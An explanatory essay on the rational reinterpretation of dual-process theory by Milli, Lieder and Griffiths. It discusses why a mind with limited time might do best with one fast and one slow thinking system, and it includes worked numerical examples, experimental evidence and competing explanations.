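# Milli, Lieder and Griffiths on why a mind might have a fast and a slow thinking system

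## What question do Milli, Lieder and Griffiths ask?

According to dual-process theories in psychology, people have a fast, intuitive, error-prone way of thinking, usually called System 1, and a slow, deliberate, more accurate one, usually called System 2. In *A Rational Reinterpretation of Dual Process Theories*, Milli, Lieder and Griffiths (2021) ask why a mind should have two systems, and not "one or 93". They answer that extra systems let a person match the amount of thinking more closely to the situation, but also add to the time and effort of choosing among them. Under a plausible range of conditions, the best compromise is to have two, one that does no deliberation and one that deliberates to gain accuracy.

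This is a claim about how a good mind would be built when thinking takes time and effort, so it depends on a standard of good thinking that accounts for both. Computer scientists worked out such a standard before psychologists adopted it.

### Dual-process theory

Someone who drives home from work by the same road every day can do it almost without thinking. One evening the driver has promised to buy milk but, driving by habit, misses the turning for the shop. To get the milk, the driver has to keep the errand in mind, picture the streets and work out a different route. Planning like this takes more time and attention than driving by habit, but it works on unusual evenings, when habit fails.

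Evans and Stanovich (2013), two leading theorists in the field, trace dual-process accounts of reasoning to the 1970s and 1980s. Similar theories developed over the same period in research on learning and on social behaviour. Three settings matter most here. In reasoning, people may accept a conclusion because it feels right or may check whether it follows. In judgment, people get an answer, such as an estimate or a probability, from a first impression and may then correct it with slower thought. In decision-making, people may repeat what has worked before or plan by thinking through the consequences of each action.

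Psychologists disagree about whether the same two systems lie behind all three, or whether there are two systems at all. Many also claim that System 1 is unconscious, for instance, or that System 2 evolved recently. Milli and her co-authors define the systems by how much each one deliberates and how accurate its answers are, so they don't need to assume any of this.

### A standard for minds with limited time

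The classical standard of rationality ignores the cost of thought. A rational person, on this view, takes the action with the highest expected utility, which means adding up how good each possible outcome would be, weighted by its probability if the person takes that action. In symbols, the best action is

a⋆ = argmaxₐ ∫ u(o) · p(o | a) do,

where u(o) is the utility of outcome o and p(o | a) is its probability given action a. Nothing in the formula charges for the work of computing it. A mind that met this standard would have no use for System 1, since it could deliberate perfectly about everything, instantly. Judged by the classical standard, then, a fast and error-prone system can only look like a defect.

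Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, argued in the 1950s that a sensible way of deciding has to suit both the environment and the limits of the mind, an idea known as bounded rationality. His best-known example is satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, illustrate it with a person who faces seven gambles and wants to win at least $5. If every payoff of the second gamble lies between $5.50 and $9.75, that person may take it without looking at the other five.

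After Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in the 1970s that people's judgments depart systematically from probability theory, many psychologists used "bounded rationality" more loosely, to mean a list of such departures, or cognitive biases. Lieder and Griffiths object that this idea is so vague that countless mental mechanisms would fit it. The claim that the mind has limits does not specify what a mind with those limits ought to do.

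The computer scientists Russell and Subramanian had already proposed a sharper version in 1995, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. They credited Simon with the right concern but noted that his work allowed no variation in the structure of the agent. A researcher could calculate the best threshold for "good enough" in certain problems, but could not ask whether a satisficing design was the right one. Their alternative was to call a program bounded-optimal if it performs at least as well in its environment as any other program that the same machine can run.

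At least one program in the set must be best, so a bounded-optimal agent can exist, whereas a perfectly rational one can exist only in trivial environments. The definition also takes speed into account. Russell and Subramanian mention a chess program that would always find the right move but might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Under one notion of rationality in artificial intelligence theory at the time, such a program counted as rational. An essay on bounded optimality published by Edge points out that deciding to pull a pedestrian out of the path of a car is useless if the decision takes more than a few seconds.

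Resource rationality is bounded optimality applied to people. For a single decision, Lieder and Griffiths define the best heuristic (here, any procedure for reaching a decision or a belief) as the one that maximises the expected utility of its result minus the expected cost of the computation:

h⋆ = argmax over h ∈ H_B of { 𝔼[u(result) | s₀, h, E, B] − 𝔼[cost(t_h, ρ, λ) | h, s₀, B, E] }.

H_B is the set of heuristics that the brain B can carry out, E is the environment, and s₀ combines what the person observes with what the person already believes. 𝔼 means an average over what might happen. In the cost term, t_h is how long the heuristic takes, ρ is the amount of mental resources it uses, and λ is the value of those resources per unit of time. This is an opportunity cost because time and attention used for one decision are unavailable for the next.

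Anchoring, the tendency for people's estimates to stay too close to the number they started from, looks different under this standard. Psychologists had long counted it as an irrational bias. Lieder (2020), in *Précis of Beyond Bounded Rationality*, describes a model in which a person adjusts an initial guess step by step. Unlimited adjustment would lead to the correct inference, but each step takes time, and after a small number of steps the gain in accuracy no longer justifies the delay, so the best stopping point leaves the estimate biased. The model predicted that the bias would grow when time matters more and shrink when accuracy matters more, and two experiments supported both predictions. "Rational reinterpretation", in the title of the 2021 article, refers to this sort of argument, which shows that an apparent flaw in thinking is what a good use of limited resources would produce.

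Researchers can abuse this argument. If they may assume any limit on the mind, they can probably find one that makes almost any mistake look sensible. Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge the danger and recommend measuring the limits independently where possible. They also do not claim that people fully meet the standard. In research on planning that they review, people achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between decision quality and time, and their mental steps agreed with the optimal strategy only about 55% of the time.

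### Choosing how to think

If thinking has a cost, a person has to settle how much of it to do, and of what kind. Deciding how to think is called metareasoning. In its ideal form, as *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) sets it out, a metareasoner picks the computation c for which

maxₐ 𝔼[u(x) | a, c] − cost(c)

is largest. The left-hand term is the value of the action a that looks best once the computation is done, with x standing for the outcome of that action. A computation that would not change the action, or would improve it by less than the computation costs, is not worth doing.

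Deciding optimally how much to think is infeasible for any mind with serious problems to solve. The value of one mental step depends on which steps will follow it, so choosing the best first step means planning the whole train of thought. With ten possible steps at each of twenty points, there are 10²⁰ sequences to compare. Comparing them also takes computation, so a person who tried to find the ideal amount of thinking could easily put more effort into that than the original decision warranted. Russell and Subramanian observe that machines face the same difficulty, since working out what to compute is often harder than the problem the computation was supposed to solve. People nevertheless manage to think longer about some things than others, usually in roughly the right places, so they must have some shortcut.

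Milli, Lieder and Griffiths (2017), in *When Does Bounded-Optimal Metareasoning Favor Few Cognitive Systems?*, suggest that a mind could keep a short menu of cognitive systems, each a fixed way of deciding that uses a set amount of computation. Its metareasoning would then only have to choose from the menu, rather than assemble a train of thought step by step. With three systems, the mind compares three options instead of 10²⁰ sequences, but it loses precision. If the menu holds only a hunch and ten minutes of careful work, a problem that needs one minute will get too little thought or too much. A longer menu would include something closer to one minute, but choosing from it would be harder.

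Dual-process theory is then the case in which a mind has two systems to choose from. A mind could have more or fewer, so a theorist can ask when two would be the best number instead of just recording that people have two. The two systems could both be moderately careful, so a full explanation also has to account for why one is fast and the other slow.

Milli, Lieder and Griffiths were all at the University of California, Berkeley, when they presented this work at the 2017 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). They wrote the conference paper as a contribution to the theory of metareasoning. It starts from the fact that optimal metareasoning is intractable, introduces dual-process theory as a special case, and studies two settings, a single choice between two alternatives and planning over a series of steps with uncertain results. The longer version,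 published in the psychology journal *Cognition* in December 2021, reverses the order. It opens with the psychologists' two systems and the question of why there are two, then uses the theory of metareasoning to answer it.

In between, Lieder completed a doctorate at Berkeley on resource rationality and Griffiths moved to Princeton University. Lieder is now at the University of California, Los Angeles. The two have kept developing the general approach, and in 2026 they published a book on it with Frederick Callaway of Dartmouth College, *The Rational Use of Cognitive Resources*.

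### Which systems to have, and which to use now

The question of which systems a mind should have in the first place is easy to confuse with the question of which of them it should use at a given moment.

Much of the earlier work in this tradition concerned the use of systems that a person already has. Lieder gives the rule in its simplest form. Faced with a problem, choose the strategy h that maximises

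𝔼[R | problem, h] − γ · 𝔼[T | problem, h],

where R is the reward the resulting decision brings, T is the time the strategy takes, and γ is what a unit of time is worth. Lieder's account of how people manage this is that they learn from experience to predict, from features of a problem, how well each strategy will do and how long it will take. In an experiment where people chose how to sort lists, this was the only one of the models compared that could account for the way they adapted their choices. But the list of strategies is an input to the rule. Someone can follow it perfectly and still be badly equipped, having too few strategies or the wrong ones, or so many that picking one is a chore.

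Milli and colleagues ask which thinking systems a mind should have in the first place. Bounded optimality suits this question because it applies to the design of a whole agent across all the situations it will meet, and that design includes the number of systems. No one has to solve this problem consciously. Lieder and Griffiths attribute the search for good mental mechanisms to evolution, development and lifelong learning, and they remark that a separate heuristic for every situation would take too many resources, not least because it would be hard to select among them. The value of a set of systems depends on how the mind chooses among them from moment to moment, so any answer about which systems to have must include an assumption about how the mind uses them.

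Some made-up numbers for the driver show how the two questions differ. Suppose getting home is worth 10 and the milk another 5, minus 1 for the effort of driving by habit or 4 for the effort of planning. Habit never gets the milk, and planning always gets it when there is milk to buy. On an ordinary evening, habit is worth 9 and planning 6. On an errand evening, habit is still worth 9, but planning is worth 11. A driver who has both systems and knows what kind of evening it is can see at once which to use.

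Whether it is better to have both systems is a separate calculation. If there is an errand one evening in five, a driver with only habit averages 9, a driver with only planning averages 7, and a driver who has both and always picks correctly averages 9.4. A second system therefore helps only if working out which one to use lowers the average by less than 0.4. With errands on half the evenings, the advantage of having both rises to 1. With an errand every evening, there is no advantage, because the driver should always plan.

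## When does their model favour two thinking systems?

The model favours two systems when the benefit of thinking varies enough between situations to make a second system worth having, but choosing among systems is demanding enough that a third is not. In their 2017 conference paper, Milli and colleagues found that the best number of systems depends on how variable the environment is and how demanding metareasoning is. They reach the same conclusion in their 2021 article, where they describe the second factor as the difficulty of deciding when to use which system.

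In the driver example, the two factors are how often the driver has an errand in the evening and how much effort it takes to choose between habit and planning. The same reasoning applies to any number of situations and systems.

### The trade-off in symbols

Suppose a mind has a set M of cognitive systems and meets various situations s, some more often than others. One way to write the trade-off is that the best set is

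The model in Milli, Lieder and Griffiths favours two thinking systems when the best pair scores higher than the best set of any other size. It assumes that the mind uses the best system in each situation, meaning the one with the highest expected utility after subtracting the cost of using it. A set's score is the average of this net utility across situations, minus a cost that depends on the number of systems. Two systems therefore beat one when having the second raises average net utility by more than it raises that last cost, and they remain the best choice if adding more would not do the same.

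The innermost part is the value of using system m in situation s, which is the expected utility u of the resulting decision minus the cost of the time the system takes. In each situation the mind uses whichever of its systems has the highest value, and 𝔼ₛ averages that value over all the situations the mind meets. The last term, C(|M|), is the selection cost, which grows with the number of systems |M|.

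An extra system never lowers average performance before the selection cost is counted, because the mind can leave it unused, but it always raises that cost. If selection had no cost, the best mind would have a separate system for each amount of thinking that situations call for. When selection has a cost, a new system has to improve decisions by enough, and in enough situations, to outweigh it. How much it can improve them depends on how varied the situations are. If every situation rewarded the same amount of thinking, adding more systems would not improve on a single system set to that amount.

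The formula assumes that a mind always picks the right system once it has incurred the selection cost. A mind that sometimes picked the wrong one would gain less from having a choice.

### What more thinking buys

Applying the formula requires knowing how much decisions improve with extra thought. The first of the two settings in the 2017 paper is a single choice between two alternatives. Vul, Goodman and colleagues, including Griffiths, had already worked out the value of thinking in such choices in *One and Done?* (2014), where they treated thinking as drawing mental samples.

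A mental sample is one imagined way the world might be, and people imagine likelier possibilities more often. For example, a driver choosing between a bridge and a tunnel to get to the airport pictures one pattern of traffic across the city and sees which route would be faster, then perhaps pictures another. After a certain number of samples, the driver takes the route that was faster in more of them.

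Some evidence suggests that people think this way and take very few samples. In an earlier study, Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum asked people to make everyday predictions, such as the total baking time of a cake that had already been in the oven for 45 minutes. The typical answer was close to the best possible prediction, but individual answers varied about as much as real baking times do, as if each person had thought of only a few cakes. Statisticians who use sampling often take hundreds or thousands of samples. Vul and colleagues asked whether taking only a few might be the best policy for someone with limited time.

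Let p be the probability, given everything the person knows, that the better-looking option is the right one. An ideal reasoner always picks that option and is right with probability p. A person who relies on samples picks it only if most of the samples favour it. If q is the probability that they do, the person is right with probability

qp + (1 − q)(1 − p).

The second term covers cases where the samples point to the worse-looking option and that option turns out to be right. When p is 0.7, someone who takes one sample is right 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a guess and 70% for the ideal reasoner.

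Samples after the first add little accuracy. When p is close to 0.5, even perfect reasoning is hardly better than guessing, and when p is close to 1, the first sample almost always gives the answer. Taking many samples helps most when p is around 0.7. If all values of p are equally likely, the formula gives an average accuracy of 67% with one sample, 70% with three, 71% with five and 75% with an unlimited number. The first sample therefore provides two-thirds of the possible improvement over guessing.

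Sampling also takes time that a person could spend on other decisions. Vul and colleagues imagine someone who has 100 seconds, needs one second to act on each decision, and earns $1 for every correct choice with no penalty for errors. If this person guesses every time, they make 100 decisions and earn $50 on average. If they take one sample before each decision, which also lasts a second, they have time for only 50 decisions and would earn $50 only if every choice were correct.

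The best number of samples depends on how long an action takes relative to a sample. If errors carry no penalty, thinking is worthwhile only if an action takes at least twice as long as a sample. If an error loses as much as a correct choice gains, guessing earns nothing on average, and a single sample is best as long as an action takes less than about ten times as long as a sample.

A person could also decide whether to stop after each sample, rather than fixing the number in advance. If someone plans to take five samples and the first three agree, the other two cannot change the majority. Vul and colleagues tested two stopping rules based on this. Under the first, the person stops when one option leads by a set margin. Under the second, the person stops when one option has a set number of samples in its favour. With either rule, the average number of samples and the earnings were nearly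 the same as with a fixed number. Even when an action took 78 or 112 times as long as a sample, the second rule worked best when the person stopped once three samples favoured the same option, which takes at most five samples.

These calculations give one number of samples, or one stopping rule, for an environment in which the payoffs and the value of time stay the same. In the terms Milli and her co-authors later used, the result is a mind with a single cognitive system. But the same person may have to choose both a supermarket queue and a house, and the best number of samples for the queue is far too small for the house.

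### A worked example with several systems

The following illustration uses numbers that do not come from the papers by Milli and her co-authors. A person makes many choices between two options. For each choice, they draw mental samples and pick the option that most samples favour. Each sample favours the right option with probability 0.7. A correct choice earns the stake, a wrong one earns nothing, and each sample reduces the earnings by 1. Stakes of 2, 20 and 100 are equally common. Each cognitive system draws a fixed number of samples, and a system that draws none guesses at random.

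The table gives the accuracy of several systems and their average payoff after subtracting the cost of their samples. It leaves out even numbers of samples above zero, because the last sample in an even number can at best produce a tie.

| Samples | Accuracy | Stake of 2 | Stake of 20 | Stake of 100 | Average over the three stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.0 | 10.0 | 50.0 | 20.3 |
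| 1 | 70% | 0.4 | 13.0 | 69.0 | 27.5 |
| 3 | 78% | −1.4 | 12.7 | 75.4 | 28.9 |
| 5 | 84% | −3.3 | 11.7 | 78.7 | 29.0 |
| 11 | 92% | −9.2 | 7.4 | 81.2 | 26.5 |

A person who can have only one system should take five samples every time, for an average of 29.0. Five is too many for the small stakes, where the effort outweighs the prize, and too few for the large one.

With two systems, the best choice is to take one sample for the stakes of 2 and 20 and eleven for the stake of 100, which raises the average to 31.5. This pair doesn't include the five-sample system, which was the best single system, because the two systems have to suit each other. Keeping the five-sample system and adding its best partner, a one-sample system, would give an average of only 30.7.

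With three systems, the best set is zero, one and eleven samples, so the person guesses when the stake is 2. The third system raises the average only to 31.7, because there is little to win or lose on the smallest stake. A fourth would not raise it further, since each of the three stakes already has its best system.

The second system therefore adds 2.5 and the third 0.2. If each system beyond the first adds the same amount to the selection cost, two systems are best whenever that amount lies between 0.2 and 2.5. At a selection cost of 1 per extra system, the person earns 29.0 with one system, 30.5 with two and 29.7 with three. At 0.1 per extra system, three systems are best, and at 3, one is best.

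Changing the stakes shows the effect of variability. Stakes of 30, 40 and 52 have the same average as before but are much closer together. The best single system still takes five samples and averages 29.0, but a second system adds only about 0.14, so at a selection cost of 1 the person should now have only one. If the stakes are 2, 100 and 1,000, the second system adds 8.3 and the third 2.3, so three systems are best at the same selection cost. Part of that increase comes from the larger sums, which make the selection cost matter less.

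The best pair in the example has one quick system and one much slower one. In their 2017 paper, Milli and colleagues also found that when two systems were best, the first was fast but error-prone and the second slow but accurate. In the example, two moderately careful systems would do worse because they would duplicate each other. A person whose systems took three and five samples would average only 30.0, compared with 31.5 for the best pair, because neither system is quick enough for a stake of 2 or thorough enough for a stake of 100.

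In the pair of systems Milli and colleagues describe in their 2021 article, System 1 does not deliberate. The fast system in the example still takes one sample, but that depends on how much a sample can achieve. The example assumes that enough thinking would always reveal the right option. By contrast, in the model Vul and colleagues used, even an ideal reasoner with p at 0.7 is wrong 30% of the time, because some of what matters can't be known in advance.

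Thinking is worth less if the example uses Milli, Lieder and Griffiths's formula for accuracy and everything else stays the same. The best single system takes one sample and earns 22.6 on average. In the best pair, System 1 now guesses without taking any samples and System 2 takes five, which earns 23.2. Adding a third system that takes one sample would raise the average to 23.4. Two systems are therefore best if each extra system lowers the average by between 0.2 and about 0.6, a narrower range than before.

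### Planning several steps ahead

Many decisions lead to others, and a choice that looks poor now may bring better results later. The second setting in the 2017 paper is planning in a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of such problems. The process consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the rewards. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action.

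The drive home is a problem of this kind. The state is where the car is and whether the driver has the milk, the actions are the possible turnings, and the rewards are getting home and getting the milk. The outcomes are partly down to chance, because a road may be closed or the shop may have run out. A driver with two possible turnings at each of ten junctions has 1,024 routes to consider, even before allowing for chance. The amount of thinking required can therefore grow much faster than in a single choice between a bridge and a tunnel.

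Milli and colleagues base their conclusions about variability, the effort of metareasoning and the fast and slow pair on both single choices and planning. The made-up numbers for the driver show why planning can favour two very different systems. Habit was worth 9 every evening. Suppose the shop is three junctions away and each junction the driver thinks ahead adds 1 to the effort. On an errand evening, looking one junction ahead is worth 8 and looking two ahead is worth 7, because the driver does the extra thinking but still doesn't see how to reach the shop. Looking three ahead is full planning and is worth 11.

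On an ordinary evening, the same four systems are worth 9, 8, 7 and 6. Looking one or two junctions ahead is never the best choice, so a driver would have no use for those two systems even if choosing between systems took no effort. In the worked example with stakes, a single sample raised accuracy from 50% to 70%, and three raised it to 78%. Here, planning helps only if it reaches the third junction, and looking one or two junctions ahead is worse than not looking ahead at all. Shorter plans would be worthwhile on a road layout with something useful at each junction.

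Uncertainty can also make a second system useless. If the driver can't know in advance whether the shop has milk, planning on an errand evening is worth 11 if there is milk and 6 if there is none. Habit is worth 9, so planning is better only if the probability of finding milk is above 60%. If the shop has milk only half the time, planning is worth 8.5 on average, so the driver should go home by habit every evening.

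## Does the model explain fast and slow thinking in people?

The model shows that a mind with limited time can do best with two thinking systems. This explains why people have two only if three more things are true. Choosing among systems must take more time or effort as their number grows, people's minds and surroundings must fall in the range where two systems are best, and people must have two distinct systems. Critics have doubts about each. Even if all three are true, another theory might explain the two systems better.

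### The cost of choosing

The argument for two systems depends heavily on the selection cost, which is the model's only reason not to have more. One worry is that this cost never stops growing. If people chose how to think by weighing the advantages and disadvantages of each option, the weighing would itself take thought, and they would have to decide how much thought to give it, and so on. Lieder and Griffiths (2017), in *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning*, note that this worry helped persuade researchers to drop the idea that people choose this way and propose instead that people learn from experience which strategies work.

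Learning stops the regress, but Milli and colleagues argue that it doesn't remove the burden of choosing. Someone who picks a way of thinking only because it has worked before still has to try each one often enough to find out how well it works. With more systems, this takes longer and leads to more poor decisions along the way.

In Lieder and Griffiths's theory, a person predicts the value of each strategy s from features of the problem, such as the number of options or the range of possible payoffs:

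V(s) = Σₖ rₖₛ fₖ − γ · Σₖ tₖₛ fₖ.

Here fₖ is the k-th feature and γ is again the value of a unit of time. The weights rₖₛ and tₖₛ represent what the person has learned from experience about how that feature affects the strategy's reward and the time it takes. The person usually picks the strategy with the highest predicted value but sometimes tries one whose value is still uncertain. The person has to learn a separate set of weights for each new strategy.

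People do learn in roughly this way, and quickly. In the sorting experiment, Lieder and Griffiths taught 100 people two methods for sorting numbers, then asked which they would use on 18 new lists. One method, merge sort, is faster for long lists that are nearly in reverse order. Participants chose it for 82% of those lists and for less than a third of the others. In a second experiment, 100 people chose between gambles under time pressure, where the best policy was to guess or skip. With practice, they went from looking at payoffs on 37% of problems to 19%, and they earned more per second.

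A third experiment tested whether people would also learn to think more. Small gambles were hardly worth the 144 participants' time at first, but then became the only way to win points. With practice after this change, participants went from looking at the payoffs on 49% of the small gambles to looking at them on 59%.

None of these three experiments varied the number of strategies to see whether choosing became harder. Lieder and Griffiths estimate that a brain could compare its predictions and pick the best strategy within a fraction of a second, which would leave learning as the main burden. But a person can keep using what they have learned for years. In the worked example with stakes of 2, 20 and 100, a third system improved the average decision by about 0.2. If a person lost 100 in total while learning when to use it, they would recover the loss after about 500 decisions, so most adults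 should have a third system. A defender of the model could answer that life keeps changing and people have to keep relearning. The burden of selecting a system would then depend on how fast life changes.

It also matters whether people have to learn about each system separately. Someone who has learned to think longer when more is at stake could use that rule to choose among 93 amounts of thinking roughly as easily as among three. Adding systems is more likely to make the choice harder when they differ in kind, as driving by habit and planning a route do, because people then learn little about one from experience with the other.

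Some direct evidence suggests that people limit the effort they spend on choosing. In *Dual-Routes and the Cost of Determining Least-Costs*, Phillips, Takeda and Sugimoto (2017) asked 23 adults to find a large red ring and report whether its notch was at the top or the bottom. The screen showed two groups of objects, each containing such a ring with its notch in the same place, so participants could search either group. In one group the ring differed from everything else in colour, while in the other only a combination of features, such as colour and shape, set it apart. The experimenters varied the difficulty of each search and tracked where people looked.

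Participants compared the two searches only when comparing them took relatively little effort. Phillips and colleagues liken this to not spending $10 to look for a bargain that saves at most $5. The experiment supports the idea that choosing between groups takes effort, but because there were always two groups, it doesn't show how that effort grows with the number of groups.

### Whether people fall in the right range

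Milli and colleagues argue that two systems are best under "a plausible range of conditions", but nobody appears to have measured whether people live under those conditions. Finding out would require measuring how much everyday situations differ in the thinking they reward, how much extra thought improves accuracy, and how much each additional system adds to the cost of choosing between them. Those measurements could easily show that two systems are best for people, or that they aren't. In the worked example, two systems were best up to a selection cost of 2.5 under one assumption about accuracy, but only up to about 0.6 under another.

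Until someone makes these measurements, the explanation can become circular. A theorist could observe two systems, assume whatever selection cost makes two the best number, and use that cost to explain why there are two. If people turned out to have three, the theorist could explain that equally well by assuming a lower cost.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis and the psychologist Gary Marcus made a broader complaint of this kind in a commentary on Lieder and Griffiths's 2020 article, saying that resource-rational analysis predicts little about how people think. Lieder and Griffiths replied that nobody has yet overcome the difficulties of testing whether people use their limited resources well, so any verdict, including Davis and Marcus's, is provisional.

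Milli, Lieder and Griffiths can also defend the approach as a way of finding hypotheses. Lieder and Griffiths point out that infinitely many mental mechanisms could produce any given behaviour, so psychologists need some way to decide which to consider first. Assuming that the mind uses its resources well is one way to narrow the options. That is a good reason to take the two-system hypothesis seriously, but researchers still have to test it.

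Researchers could avoid the circularity by teaching people several new ways to solve a task. If the model is right, people should continue to use more of these methods if their problems vary more in how much thinking helps, and fewer if they find it harder to tell which method suits which problem. The researchers could control both factors without knowing in advance how much effort it takes to choose a method.

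Lieder and Griffiths's own work on strategies suggests that two systems may be too few. To simulate how people choose between gambles, they assumed ten decision strategies from earlier research, ranging from choosing at random to calculating the expected value of every option. In Milli, Lieder and Griffiths's model, each fixed way of deciding is a system, so a person with ten strategies has ten systems, although a dual-process theorist could sort them into a fast group and a slow one.

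### Whether there are two systems at all

Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) made System 1 and System 2 widely known, but he called them "fictitious characters", as *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) recounts. Other psychologists take the division more literally but disagree about what would make the two systems distinct.

David Melnikoff and John Bargh argued in *The Mythical Number Two* (2018) that the features usually assigned to each system do not reliably occur together. Fast thinking is supposed to be effortless, unconscious and unintended, but someone who drives home by habit, with little effort, still intends to go home. If Melnikoff and Bargh are right, there may be many kinds of thinking and no natural way to divide them into two.

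Gordon Pennycook and colleagues, including Evans and Stanovich, replied that dual-process theory doesn't require all the features to go together. For them, the one defining difference is that fast thinking runs by itself once triggered, whereas slow thinking needs working memory, the small store of information a person can keep in mind at once. Differences in speed and effort often accompany this one.

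The reply also works for Milli and colleagues, whose definition leaves out most of the disputed features too. They do assume that slow thinking is more accurate, and Evans and Stanovich call it a fallacy to equate slow thinking with correct answers. The two positions are compatible because Milli and colleagues assume only that slow thinking is more accurate on average, so a person can still deliberate and get the wrong answer.

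De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking*, objects to the assumption that some answers are available only through deliberation. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. If fast thinking could produce only the wrong answer, it would be hard to explain why anyone stops to deliberate. De Neys proposes that fast thinking can produce both answers, and that people deliberate when the two feel about equally strong. On this account, the fast system runs first and its output guides the choice of whether to deliberate, whereas in the model the mind chooses a system before using it.

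Two recent projects tested whether fast and slow thinking need separate mechanisms. In *Computational models of dual system reasoning*, Purcell, Beucler and colleagues (2025) used experiments in which people answered each problem twice, first under a strict time limit and then with as long as they liked. They compared six models in which evidence builds up for the correct answer and for the tempting wrong answer until one reaches a threshold.

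In the simplest model, the process had the same settings for both answers. In the others, settings such as how quickly evidence builds up could change for the second answer, in some cases depending on the person's confidence in the first. The simplest model fit best for about 70% of participants, but Purcell and colleagues call the results preliminary. *Computational Models of Dual-Process Reasoning*, a preprint, tested six such models on bat-and-ball problems and found that all six reproduced the main patterns. Data of this kind therefore cannot yet show how many mechanisms there are.

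Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, analysed the choices of 128 people. In each of 60 tasks, they chose between two stocks using the predictions of four experts, whose past accuracy was shown on the screen. The experimenters told 67 people to decide intuitively and as quickly as possible, and the other 61 to take their time and reflect. The deliberate group took 9.2 seconds per choice on average, compared with 5.6 for the intuitive group, and made the statistically best choice 91% of the time, compared with 87%.

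Forst and Glöckner then compared how well different models fitted each person's choices, decision times and confidence. The best fit for 59% of participants was a network model in which pieces of evidence influence one another at once until they form a consistent picture. The mix of strategies did not differ significantly between the groups, though more people in the deliberate group should have followed step-by-step rules if deliberation were a different process. The network model also matched the deliberate group's choices slightly better than the other group's (95%, compared with 91%).

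This is good evidence that telling people to reflect does not make them switch to another process on this task. It is weaker evidence about snap judgments, because the intuitive group had no deadline and took more than five seconds per choice. Forst and Glöckner acknowledge that there may be a different process that their instructions did not bring out.

Brain studies provide more evidence of a division between habit and planning than between intuition and deliberation. *Old Wine in a New Bottle*, a review of dual-process terminology, describes a study in which the same brain networks were active whether people judged facial expressions intuitively or deliberately. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* (Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues, 2024) cites studies that link planning to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, and habit to the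 dorsolateral striatum, deeper inside it.

Finding that people think with a single mechanism would not refute Milli and colleagues' model. Their systems differ in how much computation they use, and one mechanism can run for a short or a long time. In the worked example, the best pair of systems used the same process, with one system taking one sample and the other taking eleven. It would be stronger evidence against the model if people used a whole range of amounts of computation. Researchers could check by raising the stakes gradually and recording how long each person thinks. If people have two systems, their thinking times should cluster around two values instead of rising smoothly. Experiments that compare a fast condition with a slow one can't show this, because the experimenter has already divided the thinking in two.

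### Two other explanations

Moskovitz and colleagues explain the fast system without assuming that thought is expensive. They start from the problem of learning new tasks. A learner who memorises every detail of past tasks copes badly with the next one, and a learner who finds a short description of what those tasks had in common copes better. They apply this idea, known as the minimum description length principle, to behaviour. Their simulated agent has two parts. A control policy π decides what to do, and a simpler default policy π₀ summarises what π usually does. The agent learns to maximise

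𝔼[R] − λ · [L(π₀) + L(π | π₀)],

where R is reward, L(π₀) is the complexity of the default, L(π | π₀) is how far the control policy departs from it, and λ sets how much simplicity matters. For the driver who needs milk, the usual road home is the default. The trip to the shop is a departure from it, which is worthwhile only when the errand matters enough.

The same agent reproduced findings from research on executive control (overriding automatic responses when they don't suit the task), learning from reward, and judgment and decision-making. In one simulation, it learned to reach two goals, one of which came up more often. When Moskovitz and colleagues removed the control policy, the agent went to the more frequent goal regardless of the instruction, much as people with prefrontal cortex damage drift towards familiar destinations. In another simulation, the agent had to name the colour of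 a printed word and, like people, responded more slowly when the word named a different colour.

The division between the default policy and the control policy was less clear in a standard test of habit and planning. The default policy behaved like habit and the control policy like planning only when the settings were carefully chosen. Most settings produced mixtures of the two, which Moskovitz and colleagues point out that people and animals often show too.

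Their account explains why one of two processes should be simple. It doesn't explain why there are two, because they built the agent with two policies. They suggest that more levels are possible but haven't tried them. Milli and colleagues let the number of systems vary, so only their theory addresses how many a mind should have.

Older work takes habit and planning as given and derives when each should be in control. Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan, in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005), proposed that the brain follows whichever system's estimates are less uncertain. Early in learning, the brain relies on planning because it makes better use of scarce experience. After long practice, habit takes over because its estimates have become reliable, while planning still accumulates errors over a long calculation.

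In *Speed/accuracy trade-off between the habitual and the goal-directed processes* (2011), Mehdi Keramati, Amir Dezfouli and Payam Piray also accounted for the time that planning takes. In their model, an animal plans only when it expects planning to improve its choice by more than the reward it could otherwise earn in that time. According to this model, the animal should rely more on habit if rewards become more frequent but its uncertainty stays the same, whereas the 2005 theory gives no reason for a change.

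Both theories are compatible with Milli and colleagues' explanation for the number of systems. Someone could accept their reason for having two and use Keramati and colleagues' rule to choose between them. The real alternative is the compression account, which gives the fast system a different purpose. If thinking took no time or effort, the mind Milli and colleagues describe would need only its most accurate system, but a simple default would still help a compressing mind learn new tasks. An experimenter could give people related tasks with no time pressure and nothing else to do, and see whether they still develop a simple default. Another test could use unrelated tasks with widely varying stakes, which would leave little to compress but still make a quick system useful for the low-stakes tasks. Both tests would reveal more about systems that people learn than about any that evolution has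 fixed.

In the compression account, the default is always running and the control policy either follows or overrides it, whereas the formula that Milli and colleagues' approach suggests has the mind use one system at a time. People are slower to name the colour a word is printed in when the word spells a different colour. This fits the compression account better, because the habit of reading interferes even when they give the right answer. However, Milli and colleagues don't specify how the mind selects a system, so their theory could allow some overlap between the two.

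### Errors and irrationality

Milli and colleagues disagree with the many writers who have treated the fast system's mistakes as proof that people are irrational. They argue that even the inconsistency from switching between systems isn't evidence of irrationality, because it "might reflect the rational use of limited cognitive resources". A person who thinks carefully about one choice and guesses at a similar one may be using a good pair of systems in the right way.

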